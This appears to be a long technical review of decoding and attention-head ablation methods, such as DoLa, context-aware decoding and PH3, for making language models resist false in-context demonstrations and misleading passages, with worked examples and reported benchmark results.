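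*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader criticism, based on models that take both images and text. It examines three methods that subtract a prediction made under degraded conditions, such as with a noisy image, and tests whether the subtraction penalizes "Yes" more when the object in question is absent from the image than when it is present. The noisy-image method did no better than chance (an AUC of 0.523, where 0.5 is chance). The other two methods reached 0.639 and 0.691, but the object's absence explained less than 3% of the variation in their corrections.

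In captioning, Bendre and colleagues traced most of the benefit to the plausibility cut-off, the same rule as DoLa's step 4. The cut-off removes unlikely tokens, so random sampling behaves more like greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Replacing the subtraction with random noise of similar size left the scores unchanged or improved them.

This explanation does not directly apply to DoLa. Chuang and colleagues used greedy decoding on TruthfulQA, StrategyQA and their mathematics test, so the cut-off could not have made token choice any greedier. The cut-off could have contributed to the results on Vicuna QA, a set of chatbot questions where they sampled randomly. The noise control would still be worth running on DoLa, especially because the contrast with layer 0 performed so well.

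### When the error enters late

With false demonstrations, the timing that motivates DoLa is reversed. When a model overthinks, the label that gains probability in late layers is often the false one. The derivation below uses DoLa's formula and invented numbers to show what this implies for the method. It is not an experimental result.

Take a task with two labels. An intermediate layer gives the true label 0.60 and the false one 0.40. The later layers then copy from the demonstrations, and the final layer gives 0.35 and 0.65. Both labels pass the cut-off, and their ratios are

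$$\text{true: } \frac{0.35}{0.60} \approx 0.58, \qquad \text{false: } \frac{0.65}{0.40} \approx 1.63.$$

Rescaled to add up to one, these become 0.26 and 0.74. DoLa has raised the false label from 0.65 to 0.74.

When two labels both pass the cut-off, DoLa always chooses the one whose probability rose between the two layers. It can therefore correct a wrong final answer only if the early layer favored the wrong label even more strongly, which is the opposite of overthinking. It can also overturn a correct final answer. If the true label's probability falls from 0.95 in the early layer to 0.90 in the final layer, the ratio of final to early probability is 0.95 for the true label and 2 for the false one, so DoLa gives the false label a probability of 0.68.

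With correct demonstrations, the true label tends to gain probability in the later layers, so DoLa would usually choose it. By this calculation, DoLa would raise accuracy on correct prompts and lower it on false ones, which would widen the gap.

The harm DoLa does depends on which early layer it selects. If that layer is close to uniform, with 0.50 for each label, the final layer's two probabilities are divided by the same number and stay at 0.35 and 0.65 after rescaling. *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that this case is common in a newer model. On 1,000 trivia questions, the predictions of the layer that DoLa selected in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average entropy of 11.75. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and the maximum for this model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is 11.76. Of the 25 most probable tokens at that layer, on average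 fewer than one was also among the final layer's top 25.

An early layer whose distribution is nearly flat over the whole vocabulary could still slightly favor one of two label words, but the contrast would then have little effect. On TruthfulQA, DoLa lowered the share of this model's open-ended answers that were truthful from 88.9% to 79.1% and raised the share that were informative from 42.0% to 66.5%. Contrasting with a nearly uniform distribution can reverse only very close choices between tokens, so some of this change may come from DoLa's penalty on repeated words.

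The result would be worse if DoLa selected a layer near the critical layer. Sakai and colleagues found that, in LLaMA-7B, DoLa mostly selects the shallowest layer it may choose from, which is layer 16 of 32 for TruthfulQA. Llama2-7B also has 32 layers, and Halawi and colleagues place its critical layer between 13 and 17. If DoLa behaves the same way in Llama2-7B, it would often subtract the predictions of one of the layers that answer best under false demonstrations.

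If DoLa contrasts the final layer with a layer that always prefers the same label, it corrects errors on one class and makes them worse on the other. Suppose the contrasted layer gives "positive" 0.80 for every review, and the final layer always gives the false label 0.65. For a negative review, DoLa divides the false label's probability by 0.80 and the true label's by 0.20. The ratios are 0.81 and 1.75, so the true label gets 0.68 after normalization. For a positive review, the ratios are 3.25 for the false label and 0.44 for the true one, so the false label's probability rises from 0.65 to 0.88.

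Yu and colleagues replace the early layer's flat prediction with a more informative one from a weakened copy of the model. They make this copy by removing the few layers whose individual removal most lowers the model's TruthfulQA score, then subtract its prediction from the full model's. This raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 77.2% to 81.4%, compared with 78.2% for DoLa. When the demonstrations are false, however, the more informative comparison could do more harm. If the removed layers include those that copy from the demonstrations, the weakened model will favor the true label, and subtracting its prediction will again strengthen the false one.

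### Mixing the layers instead

The same two predictions can restore the true label if one averages them. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, give a general formula for contrasts:

$$\text{softmax}\big(z^+ + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\big).$$

Let $z^+$ be the final layer's logits and $z^-$ the intermediate layer's. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the answer away from the intermediate layer. For $\alpha$ between −1 and 0, the formula becomes a weighted average of the two sets of logits, with weight $-\alpha$ on the intermediate layer. The invented example then gives:

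| $\alpha$ | Effect | Probability of the true label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contrast against the intermediate layer | 0.16 |
| 0 | Final layer alone | 0.35 |
| −0.5 | Equal mixture | 0.47 |
| −0.7 | Mixture favoring the intermediate layer | 0.52 |
| −1 | Early exit | 0.60 |
| −2 | Contrast against the final layer | 0.81 |

The mixture gives the true label the highest probability once the intermediate layer has a weight of just over 0.6. Averaging the probabilities directly gives almost the same threshold. If the intermediate layer gives the true label a probability of only 0.52, its weight must be almost 0.9, which makes the mixture hardly different from early exit.

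The last row is risky, although it looks attractive. Suppose correct demonstrations raise the true label's probability from 0.60 at the intermediate layer to 0.80 at the final layer. With $\alpha = -0.7$ the formula gives the label 0.67, but with $\alpha = -2$ it gives only 0.36, because it penalises every gain after the intermediate layer, including correct ones.

Chuang, Yu, Sakai and their colleagues did not evaluate their methods on false demonstrations, so their results do not test this derivation. One could test it with little new work by running GPT-J on Halawi and colleagues' permuted prompts, contrasting the final layer with layer 14, and checking whether accuracy falls below the full model's 37.4%. Running the mixtures on the same prompts, and on correct ones, would show whether any weight does better than early exit.

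### Releasing a suppressed answer

Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026), in *CoRect*, also found right answers that disappear in the late layers, but they studied cases where a passage in the context is right and contradicts what the model learned in training. They applied the logit lens to 500 such cases from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. In 282 of them, the right answer ranked first at some layer but was not the final output. It disappeared before the last layer in 154 cases and at the last layer in 128.

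These counts do not show that the model could have given all 282 answers. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that the logit lens shows what information is present at a layer, which may differ from what the model uses. Attempts to recover a readable answer may also produce only its first token. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), edits to Llama-3.1-8B's internal state recovered the first token of the right answer in 84.6% of failures, but the full answer in only 38.0%. This gap matters less for single-token class labels.

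CoRect must first estimate which token the late layers are suppressing, since the correct answer is not available to it. It runs the model on the full prompt and again on the instruction alone. It then applies the logit lens to the last few layers and averages how much the full prompt raises each token's log probability. Among the tokens with the largest increases, it gives more weight to those that occur in the context and receive much attention from the final layer. The token with the highest combined score becomes the target.

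It then edits the MLP outputs that work against the target. Let $u_\ell$ be the MLP output at layer $\ell$ and $w$ the target's row in the output matrix. If $u_\ell \cdot w$ is negative, that MLP lowers the target's score, and CoRect adds

$$-\alpha\,\frac{u_\ell \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the edit cancels the negative contribution, so an MLP that contributed −2 now contributes 0. With $\alpha = 1.5$, it would contribute +1, which would promote the target.

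Ma and colleagues tested four models on six question-answering datasets. Average exact-match accuracy rose over greedy decoding for every model:

| Model | Greedy | CoRect | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.9% | 73.0% | 6.1 points |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 63.1% | 68.5% | 5.4 points |
| Mistral-7B | 47.3% | 59.0% | 11.8 points |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 40.1% | 53.5% | 13.5 points |

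The comparison included context-aware decoding, which contrasts predictions with and without the passage without changing the model's internal state, but it did not include DoLa. On NQ-Swap, where the passages contain deliberately substituted answers, this simpler method scored 80.1% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, above CoRect's 79.3%. But CoRect had the higher average on all four models, by 1.9 to 7.5 points.

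CoRect would probably make a model more likely to adopt the errors in false demonstrations. The context raises the false label's probability, the label occurs many times in the prompt, and the copying heads attend to it. Both parts of the selection rule would therefore favor the false label as the target, and the edit would weaken any MLP that still supported the true label. This is an inference from the procedure, since Ma and colleagues did not test false demonstrations.

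The two settings also differ in which components cause the error. Ma and colleagues attribute it to MLPs that restore memorised facts, whereas information about false labels has to pass through attention heads. Applying the logit lens twice in each layer, before the attention heads and before the MLP, can separate the effects of these components. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does this to find where models lose the right answer when counting letters.

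### Rare facts

DoLa's premise is that changes in late layers tend to add facts. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *The Alignment Paradox* that wrong answers develop just as late. They studied the errors that models make with an average token probability of at least 0.95 when answering questions about often obscure facts. Such errors were 10 to 35 times as common in instruction-tuned models as in the base models they came from.

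For each answer, Huang and colleagues found the earliest layer from which the answer's first token remains the top prediction. In the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, this layer was on average 85% of the way through the layers for right answers and 89% for wrong ones. In Qwen3-8B, it was 98% for both. A rule that rewards gains in late layers will therefore reward many confident errors too. The figures for right and wrong answers are similar partly because they compared only answers that ended with high confidence.

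They then tried 24 settings of layer contrast, varying the layer, the scaling and the strength, on 200 confident errors and 200 confident right answers. A setting was acceptable only if it kept at least 97% of the right answers. The best acceptable settings gained only 2 to 4 right answers on net. One setting on Mistral-7B corrected 22 errors but made 16 right answers wrong, too many to be acceptable, for a net gain of 6. Another, on Qwen3-8B, subtracted a fifth of the next-to-last layer's raw logits and kept only 1% of the right answers.

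These settings used a fixed layer and a partial subtraction, so they are variants of DoLa. In a separate comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer contrast removed 8.3% of the confident errors while keeping 97.1% of the right answers. In that comparison, an error also counted as removed if the model declined to answer or hedged.

Missing knowledge explains part of this failure. When Mistral-7B was confidently wrong, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 42 in its final prediction on PopQA, which has more obscure questions, and 6 on TriviaQA, which covers better-known facts. Halawi and colleagues' classification tasks are easier in this respect, because the prompt lists the possible labels and an intermediate layer often ranks the true one first. The poor results on rare facts therefore do not rule out mixing layers to counter false demonstrations, but they do not support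 subtracting the earlier layer.

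## Contrasting predictions with and without the demonstrations

One can compare the model's final prediction with its answer to the same input when the prompt contains no demonstrations. False labels cannot have affected that answer, whereas an intermediate layer has already processed the demonstrations by the time it gives a readable answer. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of contrast, called context-aware decoding, to make models follow a supplied document more closely. In the paper's example, a model with outdated training data answers "Two" when asked how many World Cups Argentina has won, although the document in its prompt lists three.

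The method runs the model on both prompts and combines the two predictions before choosing each token. If the context is a set of demonstrations $D$, the score of answer $y$ to input $x$ is

$$(1+\alpha)\,\log p(y \mid D, x) \;-\; \alpha\,\log p(y \mid x),$$

which has the same form as the contrast between layers, with the unaided prediction in place of the intermediate layer's. A positive $\alpha$ favors whatever the demonstrations made more likely, and values between −1 and 0 move the answer back towards the unaided prediction, which gets weight $-\alpha$.

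Suppose false demonstrations have pushed the true label of a two-class task down to 0.35, while the model gives it 0.80 without them. With $\alpha = -0.5$, the true label scores $\sqrt{0.35 \times 0.80} \approx 0.53$ and the false one $\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.20} \approx 0.36$, so the true label ends up with a probability of about 0.59. Other settings give:

| $\alpha$ | Probability of the true label |
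|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 |
| 0 (demonstrations as given) | 0.35 |
| −0.25 | 0.47 |
| −0.5 | 0.59 |
| −1 (no demonstrations) | 0.80 |

A mixture of the two predictions chooses the true label once the prediction made without demonstrations has a weight above 0.31. But when there are only two labels, the mixture can only choose a label that at least one of the predictions ranks first. Mixing would help on SST-2 but probably hurt on QQP, where even demonstrations with flipped labels help Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

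A weight below −1 would again penalize the gains from correct demonstrations along with those from false ones. The opposite of a free-text context may also not be well defined. *Context Steering* (2024) reports that a weight of −3 on "I am of low STEM proficiency" did not make a model treat the user as highly proficient.

### What the contrast does when the context is wrong

Shi and colleagues tested only positive values of $\alpha$ and always treated the context as correct. With $\alpha = 1$, LLaMA-30B's exact-match score on NQ-Swap rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. But NQ-Swap counts an answer as correct if it repeats the substituted answer in the passage, so this increase is harmful if the goal is to resist false context. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) found a similar effect in six newer models on multiple-choice questions whose passages support a false option. Context-aware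 decoding raised the rate at which the models chose the false option from 63.6% to 73.7%.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also tested the reversal in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*. They asked each model about thousands of facts without context, phrasing each question three ways, and kept the facts it always got right or always got wrong. They then supplied a correct context for facts the model did not know and an incorrect context for facts it did know, with 400 questions in each condition. The table shows exact-match scores against the true answer, in percent.

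| Model | Context | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = -0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | right | 21.8 | 59.5 | 71 |
| Llama3-8B | wrong | 0.8 | 4.5 | 18 |
| Mistral-7B | right | 70.5 | 91.3 | 66 |
| Mistral-7B | wrong | 0.3 | 5.3 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | right | 25.8 | 89.5 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | wrong | 0.3 | 1.0 | 4 |

Putting a quarter of the weight on the prediction made without the context raised scores under wrong contexts in all three models. In Mistral and Qwen, scores fell more under right contexts than they rose under wrong ones. Llama3-8B improved under both, possibly because the mixture shortened its answers. This untuned model tends to keep copying from the context after giving the answer, which an exact-match score counts as an error.

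With the full weight on the unaided prediction, the wrong-context scores were 72 to 92%, but the right-context scores were 0 to 2%. This gap is partly due to how Jiang and colleagues selected the facts. They used statements of fact as context rather than demonstrations, so the experiment does not show how well the reversal works on false demonstrations.

### Subtracting mismatched examples

Positive $\alpha$ can hurt even when the demonstrations are correct. In *Enhancing Input-Label Mapping in In-Context Learning with Contrastive Decoding* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025), contrasting Llama3.1-8B's predictions with and without 16 correct demonstrations lowered average accuracy over seven classification tasks from 77.6% to 73.0%. The subtraction presumably removes useful knowledge of the task contained in the model's prediction without demonstrations.

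Their own method, in-context contrastive decoding, subtracts a prediction made from deliberately mismatched examples instead. It builds each of these in four steps:

1. Take a demonstration, such as a favorable film review labelled "Positive".
2. Pick a different label at random, here "Negative".
3. Draw an input that carries this label from the pool of examples.
4. Give it the original label, so that an unfavorable review is now labelled "Positive".

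The mismatched prompt $D^-$ has the same labels in the same order as the original, so bias from their frequency or order should largely cancel. The score is the one above with $p(y \mid D^-, x)$ in place of $p(y \mid x)$, and Peng and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$.

Peng and colleagues tested six Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The seven tasks were three on sentiment, two on whether one text follows from or answers another, one on news topics, and Subj, which asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 to 3.1 points, depending on the model. Subj accounted for 56% of the total gain, and the mean gain on the other six tasks was 1.1 points. The benefit also shrank with better demonstrations. When the researchers chose the demonstrations most similar to the input, Llama3.1-8B gained 0.7 points and Llama3.2-1B gained nothing.

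All of these demonstrations had correct labels. It follows from the four steps that the construction fails if the supplied labels are flipped. Suppose the pool's labels are flipped too, and the prompt contains a favorable review labelled "Negative". The method picks the other label, "Positive", and draws an input with that label from the pool, which will be an unfavorable review. It then labels that review "Negative", which is correct.

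The "mismatched" prompt therefore demonstrates the true mapping, and the method subtracts its effect. If the true label has a probability of 0.35 under the flipped demonstrations and 0.90 under the constructed ones, setting $\alpha = 1$ reduces the true label's probability to 0.03.

Random label errors do less harm than consistent ones. In a two-class task with balanced labels, if a share $e$ of the pool is mislabelled at random, a share $1-e$ of the original demonstrations is correct, compared with $e$ of the constructed ones. The contrast therefore points towards the true mapping when fewer than half the labels are wrong, gives no signal at one half, and points away from the true mapping beyond that. When the labels of four classes are consistently permuted, none of the original demonstrations are correct, but on average a third of the constructed ones are.

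### Deciding case by case

Since no fixed $\alpha$ suits both right and wrong contexts, several methods adjust it for each token or question. The worked example shows a basic difficulty with this. Label A had a probability of 0.35 with the demonstrations and 0.80 without them. If A is the true label, the method should favor the prediction made without the demonstrations, and if B is, it should favor the one made with them. The probabilities don't depend on which label is true, so a rule that uses only them gives the same answer in both cases. Such a rule can help on average only if some feature of the predictions, such as confidence, correlates with accuracy.

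The size of the disagreement between the predictions with and without the context does not seem to indicate whether the model's unaided answer is right. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) examined AdaCAD, a variant of context-aware decoding that sets $\alpha$ to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two predictions. They built a benchmark that asks the same question with right, missing or wrong facts in the prompt. Under wrong contexts, $\alpha$ for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 0.375 when the model's unaided answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong.

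In 267 cases, the model answered correctly without the context, and the context was wrong. Ordinary decoding gave a wrong answer in 19.9% of these cases, context-aware decoding in 47.9%, and AdaCAD in 69.7%. Each method was right in only 11 to 13%, so contrasting predictions with and without the context mostly replaced abstentions with errors. When the context was right, however, AdaCAD scored highest of all the methods tested.

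Jiang and colleagues compare confidence instead. If the top token is more probable with the context than without it, their method shifts the prediction further towards the context. Otherwise, it shifts the prediction back towards the unaided answer. The divergence determines only the size of the shift. On wrong contexts, this raised the exact-match score from 4.5% to 33.3% for Llama3-8B, from 5.3% to 22.5% for Mistral-7B and from 1.0% to 15.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, so even the best model still missed two thirds of the questions. On right contexts that corrected the model, Llama3-8B gained 15.5 points and the other two lost 3 to 4. Qwen2.5-7B also lost 12 points on Natural Questions when given the correct passages.

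*Parameters vs. Context* (2025) presents CK-PLUG, a method that uses entropy to detect when the context conflicts with what the model learned in training. If the context makes the prediction less certain, CK-PLUG lets the user choose how much weight to give the prediction made without the context. Otherwise it leaves the prediction unchanged. With false passages in the context, setting CK-PLUG to rely fully on stored knowledge raised the share of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers that matched that knowledge from 34.1% to 57.6%, and lowered the share that matched the false passage from 43.9% to 22.5%.

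*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) compares the model's predictions with and without the context. It uses the prediction without context when the two are similar and that prediction is confident. When they differ strongly, it normally follows the context. This protects right answers from irrelevant text but does little to keep the model from adopting a persuasive error. On 100 questions with misleading passages, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 50% without the passage, 29% with it, and 31% with the passage and the method.

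Applying these rules to the worked example shows a weakness they share. The second column assumes that more false demonstrations have lowered the true label's probability to 0.05, while its probability without demonstrations remains 0.80. These values are calculated from the formulas, not measured in experiments.

| Method | Weak copying | Strong copying |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations as given | 0.35 | 0.05 |
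| Fixed $\alpha = -0.5$ | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 0.42 | below 0.01 |
| CK-PLUG, relying on stored knowledge | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Tao and Agrawal | 0.80 | 0.05 |

When copying is weak, all of these methods move the prediction in the right direction, although the confidence rule does not move it far enough to change the answer. When copying is strong, the model becomes more confident in the false label than it was in its unaided answer. The confidence rule then favors the prediction made with the demonstrations, the entropy test no longer detects a conflict, and Tao and Agrawal's method does not fall back on the unaided prediction because the two predictions differ too much. Copying grows with the number of false demonstrations, so these methods could stop helping when errors become common.

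*Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses attention instead of output probabilities to predict whether the context conflicts with the model's memory. A small trained classifier makes this prediction from how much each attention head attends to the context and to the tokens already generated. If it predicts a conflict, the method applies a context-aware contrast with a positive $\alpha$ that grows as attention to the context weakens. Otherwise, the model decodes normally.

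Average accuracy over six question-answering datasets rose from 67.7% to 77.1% for Llama3-8B and from 59.2% to 66.1% for Mistral-7B. But Zhou and colleagues judged answers against the supplied document, and neither branch of the method can move the output towards the answer the model would give without it. If demonstrations were false, the method would strengthen the error when it detected a conflict.

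### Telling the system how far to trust the context

Pham Van and Tran argue that a system needs two further inputs: evidence about the model's own knowledge, and an estimate of how often the context is right. Their system asks the model six times for relevant facts and treats those it repeats as more reliable. The model then answers with both the context and these notes in view, and a trained classifier estimates the probability $P$ that each candidate answer is correct. For candidates that come from the context, the system adjusts this estimate:

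$$\text{logit}\,P' = \text{logit}\,P + \text{logit}\,\pi - \text{logit}\,\pi_0.$$

Here $\text{logit}\,p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, $\pi$ is the user's estimate of the share of contexts that are correct, and $\pi_0 = 0.25$ is that share in the training data. If a candidate has $P = 0.5$, its probability rises to 0.96 when the user sets $\pi$ to 0.9 and falls to 0.14 when the user sets $\pi$ to 0.05. The system answers only if the best candidate's probability exceeds 0.5.

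On the same 267 cases, it was right in 32.2% and wrong in 16.5%. It did worse where the model lacked the relevant knowledge, as on yes-or-no questions about housing law. There, with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones was 2.0 points, compared with 11.4 points for ordinary decoding. For demonstrations, a user could estimate $\pi$ by checking a sample of the labels, though the classifier would probably need retraining.

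A prompt can also instruct a model whether to rely on the context or its own knowledge. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. In a smaller test with five models, asking them to use their own knowledge lowered the rate to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model.

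### The cost of a second run

Context-aware decoding requires two forward passes for each token. For a one-word label, the extra pass adds little computation because its prompt contains only the new input. In-context contrastive decoding roughly doubles the computation because the mismatched prompt is about as long as the original. Running both prompts in parallel saves time but not computation.

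Lee and colleagues contrast the full prompt with two altered versions, one with a different passage and one with the opposite instruction. On ordinary passages, their method turned 3.7% of right answers wrong, compared with 7.1% for context-aware decoding. However, it still raised acceptance of false options to 70.0%. Lee and colleagues' method takes 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.96 seconds per question for their method and 0.50 for context-aware decoding, while Pham Van and Tran's system takes 5 to 6 seconds.

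The decoding methods also need the model's token probabilities under both prompts. Tao and Agrawal could not run their method on GPT-5.2 because OpenAI's interface did not provide these probabilities.

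## Switching off attention heads that copy false labels

Switching off the attention heads that copy false labels avoids the second run. Someone has to find these heads once for each model, but the modified model then runs at its normal speed. Like early exit, this method requires access to the model's internals, but it is more selective because the rest of the late layers keep working.

To find out which components to target, Halawi and colleagues zeroed the attention heads in the late layers, the MLPs in those layers, or both. The late layers are those after layer 16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT2-XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX. These are the same cutoffs as in the early-exit comparison, so the "late layers off" rows are the early-exit results. The table gives average calibrated accuracy over the 14 datasets.

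| | GPT-J | GPT2-XL | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted labels, full model | 37.4% | 42.0% | 45.2% |
| Late heads off | 47.6% | 46.1% | 44.4% |
| Late MLPs off | 38.0% | 42.9% | 44.8% |
| Late layers off | 47.7% | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| Correct labels, full model | 65.5% | 54.2% | 61.7% |
| Late heads off | 64.5% | 54.1% | 60.9% |
| Late MLPs off | 65.8% | 52.5% | 56.8% |
| Late layers off | 64.0% | 53.7% | 62.2% |

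In GPT-J, zeroing only the late attention heads helps almost exactly as much on false prompts as zeroing the entire late layers, while zeroing the late MLPs adds about half a point. This would be expected if the late layers go wrong by copying, which only attention heads can do. In GPT2-XL, zeroing only the heads does 1.5 points better than zeroing whole layers, but that difference is about one standard error.

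In GPT-NeoX, however, zeroing the late heads slightly lowered accuracy with both correct and false demonstrations. The zeroing may start at too late a layer in this model. In its instruction-tuned version, accuracy with correct and false demonstrations diverges between layers 10 and 13, so many of the heads that copy false labels could lie below layer 32.

Zeroing GPT-NeoX's late MLPs closes 27% of the accuracy gap between correct and false prompts, but only because accuracy on correct prompts drops by 4.9 points. Accuracy on false prompts also drops slightly, so the recovery figure is misleading.

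### False induction heads

GPT-J has 16 heads in each of its 28 layers, 448 in all, and 192 of them come after layer 16. Halawi and colleagues suspected that a few of these do most of the copying. They call such a head a false induction head and define it by three properties:

- It is label-attending: it concentrates its attention on the labels of earlier demonstrations.
- It is class-sensitive: it attends mainly to labels that follow inputs of the same class as the new input.
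- It is label-promoting: it raises the probability of the labels it attends to.

One example comes from Unnatural, a toy dataset for classifying words as animals, sports or plants. In a prompt with permuted labels, "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" are all labeled "sport". When the new input is "beet", a false induction head attends to those three labels and promotes "sport" as the answer.

The prefix-matching score measures the first two properties together. Let $\text{Att}^h(x, y_i)$ be the attention that head $h$ pays from the new input $x$ to the label of demonstration $i$, and let $c$ be the number of classes. Then

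$$\text{PM}^h = \sum_{i:\ \text{same class as } x} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{c-1} \sum_{i:\ \text{other classes}} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i).$$

Suppose there are three classes, and a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels of same-class demonstrations, 0.1 in total on labels from the other two classes, and 0.3 on the rest of the text. Its score is $0.6 - 0.1/2 = 0.55$. A head that puts 0.3 on the labels of each class scores $0.3 - 0.6/2 = 0$, because it attends to labels without distinguishing their classes. A head that puts no attention on labels also scores 0.

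This formula doesn't depend on whether the labels are correct. A head with a high score would presumably copy correct labels from correct demonstrations just as strongly, so these heads are "false" only because of the prompts in which they do harm.

Halawi and colleagues averaged each head's score over prompts with false labels from the Unnatural dataset. In GPT-J, GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX, scores were low in the early layers and rose at about the depth where the accuracy gap appears. They then zeroed the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. Across the 14 real datasets, this reduced the accuracy gap by 38.9% on average and lowered accuracy on prompts with correct labels by only 1.3 points. The average reduction in the gap was 31% with random labels and 15% with half-correct labels.

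Removing five heads therefore closes about as much of GPT-J's gap as removing all 192 late heads, which closes 40%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first averages the percentages for each dataset, while the second is calculated from the average accuracies. The researchers chose the five heads using a toy task with made-up permutations rather than the 14 datasets, which counts in favour of the result. A user could also find the heads without labelled data from their own task.

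More than half of the gap remains. Removing 15, 35 or 75 heads helped more than removing five on Unnatural, but that is the dataset used to select the heads. Other copying heads may remain in the model, and zeroing a head may itself do damage if the head's output is normally far from zero.

### How good are the controls?

As a control, Halawi and colleagues removed five heads at random, which seems to have had little effect in either direction. It barely raised accuracy on false prompts. The average gap widened by 16.5% in the half-correct condition and 18.7% in the random-label condition, but nearly all of that comes from a single dataset, on which the gap apparently more than tripled. The original gap there must have been tiny, so even a small change would be a large percentage.

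The random heads apparently came from the whole model, and fewer than half of GPT-J's heads lie after layer 16. The control therefore can't show whether removing any five late heads would have helped. Testing that would require drawing the random heads from the same layers as the selected ones.

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) used this stricter control on a related error. Their prompts update the same item several times (a user's meal preference might change from gluten-free to Mediterranean), and models sometimes answer with an old value. In Pythia-160M, removing heads selected for promoting old values corrected 38.4% of these errors on new prompts, compared with 8.7% for removing random heads from the same layers.

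Guo and colleagues also located the fault within the heads. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. These comparisons determine where the head attends, and it passes on information from those positions. Replacing selected inputs to a single head's key recovered 75% of the difference in answer scores between failed and successful runs, compared with 6% for random inputs. The part of the head that passes on information worked normally. If the same holds for false induction heads, they fail because of where they attend.

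The prefix-matching score does not measure the third property, so Halawi and colleagues checked it separately on Unnatural. They applied the logit lens to each head's own output and subtracted the correct label's score from the permuted label's. For the five heads, the permuted label scored 6.5 higher on average. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41.

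The researchers describe normalising each head's output by itself, which would scale even a small output up to full size, so the number 6.5 does not measure how much a head changes the model's final scores. The test shows which label these heads favour, and the ablation is better evidence of how much they matter.

### Choosing heads by their effect on the answer

A head can attend to a label without changing the answer. PH3, the method in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), selects heads by measuring how each one affects the output rather than by attention weights. It addresses conflicts between a false statement in the prompt and a fact the model learned in training. A typical prompt states that the capital of France is Rome and then asks for the capital. Jin and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly without the false statement.

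They found two kinds of heads with opposite effects in the middle and late layers. Memory heads promote the answer learned in training, here "Paris", and context heads promote the one in the prompt, "Rome". To score the heads, they used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes one head at a time while holding the others fixed:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and record the output of every head.
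2. Replace "France" with an unknown token in both the statement and the question, run the model again, and record the outputs.
3. Run the full prompt once more with every head fixed at its output from step 1, except for one head, which gets its output from step 2.
4. Compare the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome" in steps 1 and 3.

Let $P$ be the probabilities in step 1 and $\tilde P$ those in step 3. The head's memory score is the average over prompts of

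$$\big(P(\text{Paris}) - P(\text{Rome})\big) - \big(\tilde P(\text{Paris}) - \tilde P(\text{Rome})\big).$$

Suppose the model gives "Paris" 0.30 and "Rome" 0.60 on the full prompt, and 0.40 and 0.50 after the replacement. The score is $-0.30 - (-0.10) = -0.20$. It is negative because the head's normal output moves the answer away from what the model learned. If the other heads were not held fixed, their outputs might also change in response to the replacement and obscure the tested head's contribution.

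PH3 then zeroes the heads with the lowest memory scores. Jin and colleagues used 200 development prompts to choose the share of heads to remove, from values between 1% and 15%. Removing 5% usually worked well, which is about 22 heads in GPT-J. Scoring all 448 heads in GPT-J takes 448 patched runs for each prompt, whereas one ordinary run gives the prefix-matching score of every head.

On questions about capitals, pruning the heads raised the share of answers that matched the model's memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, averaged over eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Pruning the same heads also helped on three other relations, though usually less. The table shows this share before and after pruning.

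| | GPT-J | LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 37.5% → 93.3% | 46.3% → 98.1% |
| Official language | 41.5% → 63.3% | 18.8% → 73.7% |
| Country of a city | 54.0% → 58.9% | 52.9% → 76.9% |
| Continent of a country | 43.2% → 75.1% | 30.9% → 90.5% |

Instructing these older models to ignore the context often had the opposite effect. On questions about capitals, the instruction lowered the share of answers from memory from 37.5% to 29.8% in GPT-J and from 60.6% to 0.4% in LLaMA2-13B.

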